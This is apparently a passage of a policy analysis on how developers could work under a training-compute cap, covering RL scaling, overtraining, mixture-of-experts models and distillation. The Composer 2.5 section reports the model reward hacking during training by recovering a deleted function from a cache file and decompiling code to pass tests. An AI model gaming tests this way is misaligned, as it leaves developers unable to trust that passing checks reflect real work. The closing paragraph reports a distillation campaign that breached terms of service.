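Epoch AI's more favourable figures concern the initial use of RL. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that o1's reasoning training was worth about nine times the training compute of GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. It uses a similar factor in an example for GPT-4.5, in which $2 million of post-training with the new techniques and $20 million of pretraining could match $2 million of older post-training and $200 million of pretraining. That is an excellent return per FLOP, but the return on each further tenfold increase could still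 be poor. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL would go from 1% of pretraining to 100% in eight months, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected the growth to last not much more than another year.

### How much a rollout can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect weak returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so each token provides about 3 bits for most of the run.

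A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information for an entire rollout, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it averages 0.08 bits. Rollouts in the o1 period probably ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so the model could learn less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout might need a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would make the difference about three million times.

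These are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Graded scores can carry more than one bit. Much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a forum comment. A constant disadvantage, however large, would shift the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute to the right without flattening it. The curve would flatten only if the disadvantage grew during training, as it would if rollouts kept getting longer. A few bits can also matter a great deal if the pretrained model already has several approaches to a problem and needs only to learn which one works.

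Ord guesses that the shortage of information will limit breadth more than depth. RL would make models very strong in the areas that developers train on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pretraining runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, both improved at mathematics after training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other worse. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The accuracy of Meta's frontier model rose smoothly on tasks it had not seen in training, though Meta does not say how different those tasks were from the training tasks.

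If breadth has to come subject by subject, developers need tasks in every subject. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the market that supplies them. A working copy of a website for an agent to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Automatic methods produce more tasks at lower cost, but they discard many candidates. One pipeline got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 GitHub code changes, because each task needed tests that failed before the change and passed after it. A developer with money left over from pretraining could buy many more tasks, but experts would still need time to design and check them.

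### Fitted curves and ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, an S-shaped curve fits well:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after compute C, and R_0 is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their recipe, ScaleRL, gave these fits on mathematics problems:

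| Setup | Ceiling (A) | Half the gain (C_mid, GPU-hours) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same model, longer rollouts | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The longest run used the larger batches and took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The values in the table imply that the run had achieved 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so ten times more compute could have added at most the remaining 2%.

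The ceiling depends on several choices that a pretraining cap would not restrict. Longer rollouts and larger batches raised it by slightly more than the study's error margin of 0.02. In an earlier version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. But the larger model had the highest ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that RL and pretraining partly complement each other, so limiting one would reduce the value of the other.

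These experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs. Even counting each of the study's newer chips as two or three H100s, its longest run was about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's.

Work from 2026 makes the ceilings look less certain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two fitted about equally well over the first 200 training steps. When the researchers extended training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened in line with the S-curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Meta also found straight-line gains for Muse Spark, but plotted them against training steps and gave no compute figures. A straight line over a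 limited range can be the middle of an S-curve, so neither result rules out a ceiling with more training.

A developer can also reach a limit on how many rollouts per problem are worth generating. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, they tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem, and 512 remained the best. They expected such a limit for a fixed model and problem set, much as enlarging a network stops helping when the training data stay the same.

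In games, where an agent can learn from scratch, how regular progress looks depends partly on how researchers measure it. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games with up to 10^19 FLOP. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, based on which agent does better in the same game situations, rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This trend held across a hundredfold extrapolation. However, the researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law, and results from small games are weak evidence about language models.

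### OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. If they are right, a cap on pretraining compute would not have restricted any of those releases.

Epoch AI's work does not confirm the shared base. It treats GPT-4o as a plausible base for o3 but calls that pairing its most speculative, and says OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. Its account of GPT-5 does not name the base model. OpenAI does not disclose which base models it uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders infer the base from a model's knowledge cutoff and price. Neither clue can easily distinguish an unchanged base from one that OpenAI refreshed with newer data.

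The weaker version of the claim has better support, because OpenAI stayed at the frontier for over a year without releasing a flagship built on a larger pretraining run. Kourabi and Patel attribute the lack of such a release partly to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed, which makes the episode more like a cap than if OpenAI had freely chosen not to scale up pretraining. Their article also says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period, so RL let OpenAI keep up with rivals that were using both RL and larger pretraining runs.

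The period also began with RL at a tiny share of training compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3 alone, but the same increase would add far more to total training compute for a developer whose RL already matches its pretraining. OpenAI eventually went back to pretraining, and the period ended in April 2026 with the release described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

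### Cursor's Composer 2.5

The facts are better established for Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the model is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the earlier Composer 2 started from the same checkpoint. Any difference between the two therefore comes from what Cursor did to that checkpoint.

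According to Cursor, 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the original training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had, and a cap on the original pretraining run alone would have covered only that 15%. The 85% includes both RL and continued pretraining, in which the model goes on learning to predict text or code, but Cursor doesn't give the split. How much compute a pretraining cap would leave out depends on whether it counts continued pretraining.

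| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |

According to these figures, which Cursor published, the later training brought the model roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 stayed 13 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. The comparison covers only coding, which Cursor trained for, so it is consistent with Ord's view that RL increases depth more readily than breadth.

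Cursor also describes two problems it met during training. The first was that the model began to solve most of its tasks, which leaves GRPO-style methods with little to learn from. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. The second problem was that the model sometimes found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. More compute makes this worse if it improves the model's ability to exploit the tests faster than its ability to program.

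When rollouts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, it is also hard to tell from the final score which step went wrong. Cursor addressed this by inserting a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of a mistake and seeing how it changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make those predictions without the hint. This gives feedback on particular tokens and partly gets around Ord's limit of one bit per rollout.

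Cursor's next step is to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Like OpenAI, Cursor expects a bigger base model to be worth paying for after a lot of RL on the old one.

### New abilities or existing ones

If RL only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, then pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and a cap on pretraining keeps that limit from rising. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves as many problems as the RL-trained one, RL has probably made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

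Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL most often improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. However, on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems their Qwen model solved from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

They also compared the Qwen model's methods before and after RL, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL created new methods, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Their mathematical model shows that shifting weight among existing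 methods can by itself raise or lower the number of problems solved in a fixed number of attempts.

The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable is often less important to a developer. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts is useless for that problem unless checking answers takes almost no effort. If RL raises the rate to one in two, it has added the ability for practical purposes. The effect is larger on long tasks, where small error rates add up. Epoch AI also says RL has made some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

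The pretrained model matters most where success is very rare. If it solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, 98% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. With 512 rollouts per group, about 40% contain at least one success, but generation takes 32 times as much compute. A developer could also start with easier versions of the problem or give partial credit. All three methods help RL improve the model on problems it rarely solves. Larger groups do so mainly through more generation, which a count of parameter updates leaves out.

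More pretraining also helps RL by making the first successes less rare. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested pretraining and RL together in chess, using models that learned first from human play and then through RL. Longer pretraining consistently increased the share of problems that the models could solve given many attempts. Chess is much narrower than language, but the result fits the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found for their larger model. It suggests that a pretraining cap would still limit how much RL could improve models.

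## Smaller models trained on more data

A developer can reduce the compute needed for both inference and RL rollouts by overtraining a smaller model. Epoch AI classes overtraining as a technique that lowers inference compute at constant performance but raises training compute, which is what a cap limits.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

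L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Training on more data shrinks only B/D^β, so it can offset the loss from having too few parameters but can't remove that loss.

With training compute fixed at C = 6ND, doubling the data (D) means halving the parameters (N). The compute-optimal balance, where the loss is lowest, is the point at which a 1% increase in either would help equally, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that, as compute increases, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this finding, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

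Their fitted constants turned out to be wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The old constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own design. The new constants give about 20 but are still uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293 on B alone. The usual fitting method also starts from a grid of initial guesses whose limits are "entirely heuristic", according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

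### The price of a quarter-size model

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model with a quarter of the parameters.

1. At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.974.
2. At 17.5 billion parameters, the parameter term rises to 0.1320, an increase of 0.0505.
3. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall by 0.0505, to 0.0247. That is about a third of its old value.
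4. The data term falls slowly as data increases, so cutting it to a third takes 21 times as much data, or about 29 trillion tokens.
5. Training compute rises from 5.9×10^23 to 3.1×10^24 FLOP, a factor of 5.2.

The developer uses about five times the training compute to get a model that needs a quarter of the compute per token. This result is sensitive to the constants. With the original constants, the same reduction in compute per token would seem to need only about 19% more training compute.

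Without a cap, training a smaller model on more data reduces total compute once the model has processed enough tokens in use. The quarter-size model uses 1.05×10^11 fewer FLOP per token than the original, so it makes up for its extra training compute after about 24 trillion tokens. A half-size model needs only 30% more training compute than the original and makes up for it after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The quarter-size model uses less total compute than the half-size one only after about 66 trillion tokens.

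Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a general method. For a chosen loss and an expected number of inference tokens D_inf, they find the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that minimise total compute, 6ND + 2N·D_inf. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion inference tokens. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data reaches that quality with 28% less total compute, but its training compute is 29% higher.

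Overtraining saves money sooner than it saves FLOP, because chips may use only about 1% of their peak speed when generating text, against about 50% in training. For 2 trillion tokens of demand, Sardana and colleagues calculate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.3% more FLOP than the alternative that uses the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. These examples use the original constants, so they probably underestimate the cost of overtraining.

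### Overtraining at the cap

With the cap growing by a factor of 1.58 a year, a developer whose run is already at the cap would have to wait 3.6 years to use five times the compute. Until then, it can only divide the same training FLOP differently between parameters and data, and accept a higher loss.

The table applies the re-fitted formula to a Chinchilla-size budget, though the ratios are nearly the same at any scale. The third column gives the share of the budget that an optimal run would need to reach the same loss. The last column estimates the inference compute needed for equally good answers, based on the GPQA comparison, where offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took 14.4 times as many tokens.

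| Parameters | Training tokens | Optimal run with the same loss | Inference compute for equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100% | 100% |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 83% | 62% |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 50% | 56% |
| 8.75 billion | 11.2 trillion | 23% | 68% |

Shrinking the model to a quarter is equivalent to giving up half of the training compute, or about a year and a half of permitted growth. In return, the developer saves perhaps 44% of its inference compute. Shrinking it to an eighth saves less, because the weaker model needs many more tokens. If the exchange rate is 1.4 orders of magnitude instead of 1.16, the best saving is only about 35%. Both rates come from a single benchmark, so the table is a better guide to how the savings vary with model size than to their exact amounts.

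The trade is more favourable when a model can make repeated attempts and an automatic check can pick out a correct one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* set separate limits on training and inference compute, similar to the position of a developer with capped training and a fixed number of inference chips. With 2.56×10^19 training FLOP, the best overtrained models beat the best compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks. On a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, the inference budget allowed a 37-million-parameter model 27 attempts per question, and it succeeded on 49.9% of them. The same budget allowed a 455-million-parameter model about two attempts, and it succeeded on 27.3%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the best degree of overtraining was somewhat lower. But the experiments assumed a perfect check that takes no compute, and every model had fewer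 than a billion parameters.

Overtraining therefore suits a capped developer that has more work for its models than its chips can handle, especially if a computer can check the results. Smaller models also use less compute per token in RL rollouts. If the cap counts rollouts, a model a quarter of the size can generate and train on four times as many tokens with the same amount of capped compute. The advantage is smaller than the token count suggests if, as Khatri and colleagues found, larger models learn more from each unit of RL compute.

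Overtraining a small model is a poor choice for a developer that mainly wants the best possible answers to a few hard questions. Once generating more tokens stops improving the answers, using less compute per token can't make up for the quality lost in training. A growth cap also weakens the original reason for overtraining, which was to save inference compute. In year three of the earlier example, the fleet has grown 27-fold and the largest permitted training run only fourfold, so training compute is scarce and inference compute is relatively plentiful. The developer should use its spare inference compute before it sacrifices training quality to save more. It can also train two models, because a cap on the largest run still allows a compute-optimal model for hard problems and a smaller one for ordinary customers.

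Developers may run out of text first. For a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the formula recommends about 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit it. A model a quarter of that size would need over 140 trillion tokens to use the same compute, compared with the roughly 15 trillion used for Llama 3.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, add revenue to the calculation by modeling a company that pays for both training and inference and can charge more for a better model. They calculate that parameters and data in the Chinchilla formula have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76, so each is a poor replacement for the other. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that neither can replace the other at all. Under that assumption overtraining is never profitable, so their results apply mainly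 to how much to spend on training rather than to how far to shrink a model. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) adds features such as the width of the network's layers to the scaling law, because models of the same size can differ in how efficiently they run. A developer at the cap could use the extended law to make inference cheaper without shrinking the model.

### How small a model can get

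In *Go smol or go home* (2023), de Vries calculated how much extra training a smaller model needs to match a compute-optimal one. He placed a "critical model size" at around 30% of the optimal size. He expected further shrinking below that to become nearly impossible, though he described it as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold. He used the original constants, and the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with the new ones.

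| Size, relative to the optimal model with the same loss | Training compute, original constants | Training compute, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| 50% | 1.20× | 1.26× |
| 30% | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| 25% | 2.9× | 4.6× |
| 20% | not given | 15× |

The factor at 25% is a little lower than the 5.2 in the worked example, mainly because Chinchilla is already slightly smaller than the re-fitted optimum. Under the formula, even with unlimited data, when the data term disappears, a model needs about 10.7 billion parameters, or 15% of Chinchilla's, to reach Chinchilla's loss.

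Sardana and colleagues tested very long training directly by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the end, and they concluded that they had no evidence for a critical size. But this result is consistent with the formula, which predicts that a small model's loss keeps falling as data increases but never gets below a floor set by its size. Refuting de Vries would require showing that a very small model can match a much larger optimal one, and continued improvement is not enough to show that.

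Their other main result is that the formula overestimates the benefit of very long training when it is fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data. This suggests that overtraining takes more compute than such a fit predicts. The quarter-size model in the worked example would see about 1,700 tokens per parameter, and Sardana and colleagues went beyond 1,000 only with their smallest model, so the estimate of five times the compute may well be too low.

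Models with equal loss may also differ in their abilities. Sardana and colleagues found that average scores on a broad set of benchmarks followed the loss closely, but an average can miss differences in rare skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks, such as learning a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. They varied the frequency of the tasks from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches, and found that only the larger models learned the rarer ones.

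Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference. When a rare example appears, training adjusts some parameters to fit it. In a small model, common tasks need the same parameters, so training on them undoes the change before the next rare example appears. A larger model has room for both, so the learning accumulates. In a simplified model of the process, they show that this can happen even with unlimited data and a small model that could represent the solution. They did not test overtrained language models, so they have not shown that the problem persists in practice after long training. They also suggest including the rare task more often in the training data, which requires no extra parameters. This works for skills the developer can identify in advance.

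### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers are split into blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count towards training compute. A FLOP cap therefore limits the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, but not the model's total number of parameters.

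This architecture does save training FLOP. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a mixture that has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, with a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. In experiments on more than 300 models, they also found that the advantage grows as the compute budget rises and as the share of active parameters shrinks. But they describe the architecture as already dominant, so today's models already have much of this gain, and developers could not get it a second time under a cap.

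Developers could still make models sparser, with a smaller share of their parameters active. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) added sparsity to the scaling law and treated it as having an optimal level. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found no such optimum when they limited only FLOP. The predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the highest level their data covered, where 1.5% of the parameters were active.

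In their analysis, hardware limits how sparse a model should be. Chips have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them, which leaves less time for useful calculation. For four servers running for five days, the best model was less sparse than it would have been if only FLOP mattered. A FLOP cap does not count the time chips spend waiting, so a developer with more chips than it is allowed to use on one run can accept slow, inefficient training in exchange for a lower loss per FLOP. Very sparse models therefore suit a capped developer better than small, overtrained ones, at least until memory and communication demands become too great.

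### The trend towards smaller models

Developers started overtraining heavily even though no cap was in place. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* links the change to inference becoming a large part of a model's cost as demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Meta kept its largest model at 70 billion parameters from Llama 2 to the first Llama 3 release, but increased the training data from 2 trillion to about 15 trillion tokens.

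Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of models' parameter counts to the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute falls by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. De Vries instead compares models with the same loss. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the worked example is 25% of the optimal size for its loss but only about 10% of the optimal size for its training compute.

The re-fitted formula puts Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, at about 28% on Ruiloba Portilla's scale. If that percentage were multiplied by 0.58 each year, a similar model would be at 9% two years later. At 9%, a model needs more than five times the training compute of an optimal model to match its loss. The trend should therefore slow unless better data or training methods change the formula's constants.

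Part of the apparent trend toward overtraining may come from developers switching to mixture-of-experts models. Ruiloba Portilla counts only the active parameters of these models but compares them with an optimum for dense models. Tian and colleagues found that, for the same training budget, the best mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on more data. It uses about 63% as much compute per token at 3×10^20 FLOP, the largest budget behind their fit, and about half as much when the fit is extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP. A developer that switched from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model could therefore appear to jump about a year along the trend without overtraining any more than before.

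## Distillation and data written by models

Overtraining may need more text than a developer has. Distillation gets more out of each token by training a student model on the outputs of a more capable teacher. The student can become better than expected from its own training compute.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Ordinary training text shows a model only which token came next. A teacher model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which carries more information. After "The capital of Australia is", the text contains "Canberra", while a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "purple". In the classic form of distillation, training adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities match the teacher's. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models usually need the same vocabulary.

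A student can also train on text that the teacher wrote, such as worked solutions, the same way it trains on text written by people. This requires only the text, so the teacher can be a model that another company sells access to.

In on-policy distillation, the student model attempts a task, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token of its own attempts, including where it goes wrong, whereas RL usually provides one score for a whole rollout.

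The table gives the compute per token for a student with N_S active parameters and a teacher with N_T. In the example, the student has 8 billion parameters and the teacher is Llama 3.1, with 405 billion.

| Form of distillation | Student | Teacher | Example, student + teacher (billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | 6N_S | 2N_T | 48 + 810 |
| Training on the teacher's text | 6N_S | 2N_T | 48 + 810 |
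| Grading the student's attempts | 10N_S | 2N_T | 80 + 810 |

The teacher's part is the same in every row because reading a token and writing one take about the same number of FLOP. If the developer keeps only one in ten of the teacher's answers, that part is ten times larger per token kept. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the 10N_S for on-policy distillation into 2N_S to write the attempt, 2N_S to recompute the probabilities of its tokens and 6N_S for the update. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) uses the same breakdown. The earlier figure of 8N for RL omits the recomputation.

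A developer can store a teacher's text or probabilities and train many students on them. On-policy distillation doesn't allow this reuse, because each student generates new outputs that the teacher must process. In experiments with 128-token outputs, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that one on-policy update takes about 3.6 times as much compute as an update on stored outputs.

Training the teacher takes far more compute still. Suppose the student in the example learns to match the teacher's probabilities on a trillion tokens. The student's updates take 4.8×10^22 FLOP and the teacher's outputs take 8.1×10^23, while training the teacher, Llama 3.1, took 3.8×10^25. The student's updates are about 1/800 of the total, so the compute attributed to a distilled model depends almost entirely on whether the count includes the teacher's.

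### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when matching probabilities beats ordinary training. With the 2N rule, their formula for the total becomes

total FLOP ≈ 6N_S·D_S + 2N_T·D_S + 6N_T·D_T

where the student trains on D_S tokens and the teacher trained on D_T. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's outputs and the teacher's training.

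If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training until the student's training compute reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Past that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because with enough data the student no longer needs the extra information from the teacher. Distillation therefore suits a developer that has plenty of chips but is short of text.

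Busbridge and colleagues find that ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation if the developer has to train the teacher for a single student. Distillation can reduce total compute only when the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. For example, Llama 3.1 makes sense as a teacher for an 8-billion-parameter student only because Meta had other reasons to train it. A developer that trains a teacher for one large student, with more than 10^25 FLOP to spend, should divide the compute about equally among training the teacher, running it to produce training targets, and training the student.

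A stronger teacher model can produce a worse student. In these experiments, the teacher's size and data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss improved the student at first but eventually harmed it, apparently because a weak student cannot imitate a much stronger model. A developer may therefore need a medium-sized teacher for its smallest students.

### What students gain and what they miss

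A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) fine-tuned open models of three sizes, with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and measured the energy each step used. To score quality, they averaged the share of the teacher's benchmark results that the student achieved.

| Student's parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Matching probabilities | Training on the teacher's text |
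|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.69 (7.0 kWh) | 0.70 (16.9 kWh) | 0.71 (16.7 kWh) |
| 7 billion | 0.90 (19.5 kWh) | 0.78 (28.4 kWh) | 0.79 (28.3 kWh) |
| 13 billion | 0.99 (34.6 kWh) | 0.82 (42.5 kWh) | 0.85 (40.7 kWh) |

Neither of the smaller students came close to the next larger model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Producing the teacher's outputs took about 11 kWh, more than the entire ordinary fine-tuning run for the smallest student. These figures exclude the energy used to train the teacher. Sharing the outputs among five or six students would remove the energy disadvantage at 7 billion parameters but would not raise the score.

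This small experiment used one teacher and examples of at most 1,024 tokens, so it is weak evidence about what a frontier developer could achieve. The results also varied by test. On a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 55 when trained to match the teacher's probabilities and 69 after ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, matching probabilities gave a slightly higher score, 76 compared with 74.

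He, Yen and colleagues (2026) examined a similar split more closely in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, distilling into 1-billion-parameter students during both pretraining and mid-training. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model continues to predict tokens, but from a smaller and better body of text. During pretraining, moderate distillation tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall. During mid-training it still improved reasoning, but the students learned facts more slowly than with ordinary training.

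This happens because the teacher is confident about the next step of a calculation but much less confident about the next word of a web page. By the start of mid-training, a student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of those on which it was least confident. On the facts the student had not yet learned, the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, and distillation pushed the student towards the right one only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

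He and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using the teacher only on tokens where it was confident. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores after mid-training were 71% higher than with ordinary training, and recall was only slightly lower. After post-training, the reasoning advantage was still 32%, and the gap in recall had closed. These comparisons use equal numbers of tokens, but running a 7-billion-parameter teacher beside a 1-billion-parameter student raises the compute per token from about 6 billion FLOP to 20 billion, so part of the gain comes from using 3.3 times as much compute.

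On-policy distillation is an alternative to RL, which can use the same rollouts. Liu and colleagues found that RL generally gave higher accuracy per FLOP when the teacher was an existing external model. On a coding test, the best distilled student peaked at 36.7%, while RL reached 46.4% with less than 2% of the compute the student had used by that point. Distilled students' answers also grew longer until they hit the length limit, which increased the compute needed for each further step.

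Distillation works better when the teacher has been trained with RL on similar problems. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a teacher to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 46.3 to about 56 by on-policy distillation. They reached 59 by using the teacher's preferences to weight the RL updates. Distillation alone improved the student quickly, but the gains then levelled off, and it worked poorly when the teacher came from a different model family.

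The most efficient teacher that Liu and colleagues tested was a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL. Distillation brought the student up to the copy's accuracy in mathematics with 50 times fewer FLOP than the RL had needed. When both methods used the same number of rollouts per problem, it needed six times fewer. Distilling a single copy saves no compute overall, because the developer has already spent the compute to train that copy with RL. But a developer can save compute by training one copy on mathematics and another on code, then distilling both into one model. The distillation added 5.2% to the compute for two subjects and 8.0% for four. For two subjects, the whole procedure took 42% fewer FLOP than running RL on both at once. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 already combine specialists in this way, so developers would get some of the benefit even without a cap.

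### Where the teacher comes from

A developer can keep using a teacher model trained before the cap instead of training a new one. How much this helps depends on where the cap starts. Under the 0.2 OOM proposal, GPT-4 would have stayed above the cap until 2029, and developers could have trained smaller models on its outputs until then. If the cap starts from the current record for training compute, developers can train a larger teacher within a year, and better methods will make the old one even less valuable.

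The teacher can also belong to another developer. In the clearest example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models that breached Anthropic's terms of service. The exchanges focused on coding by agents and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

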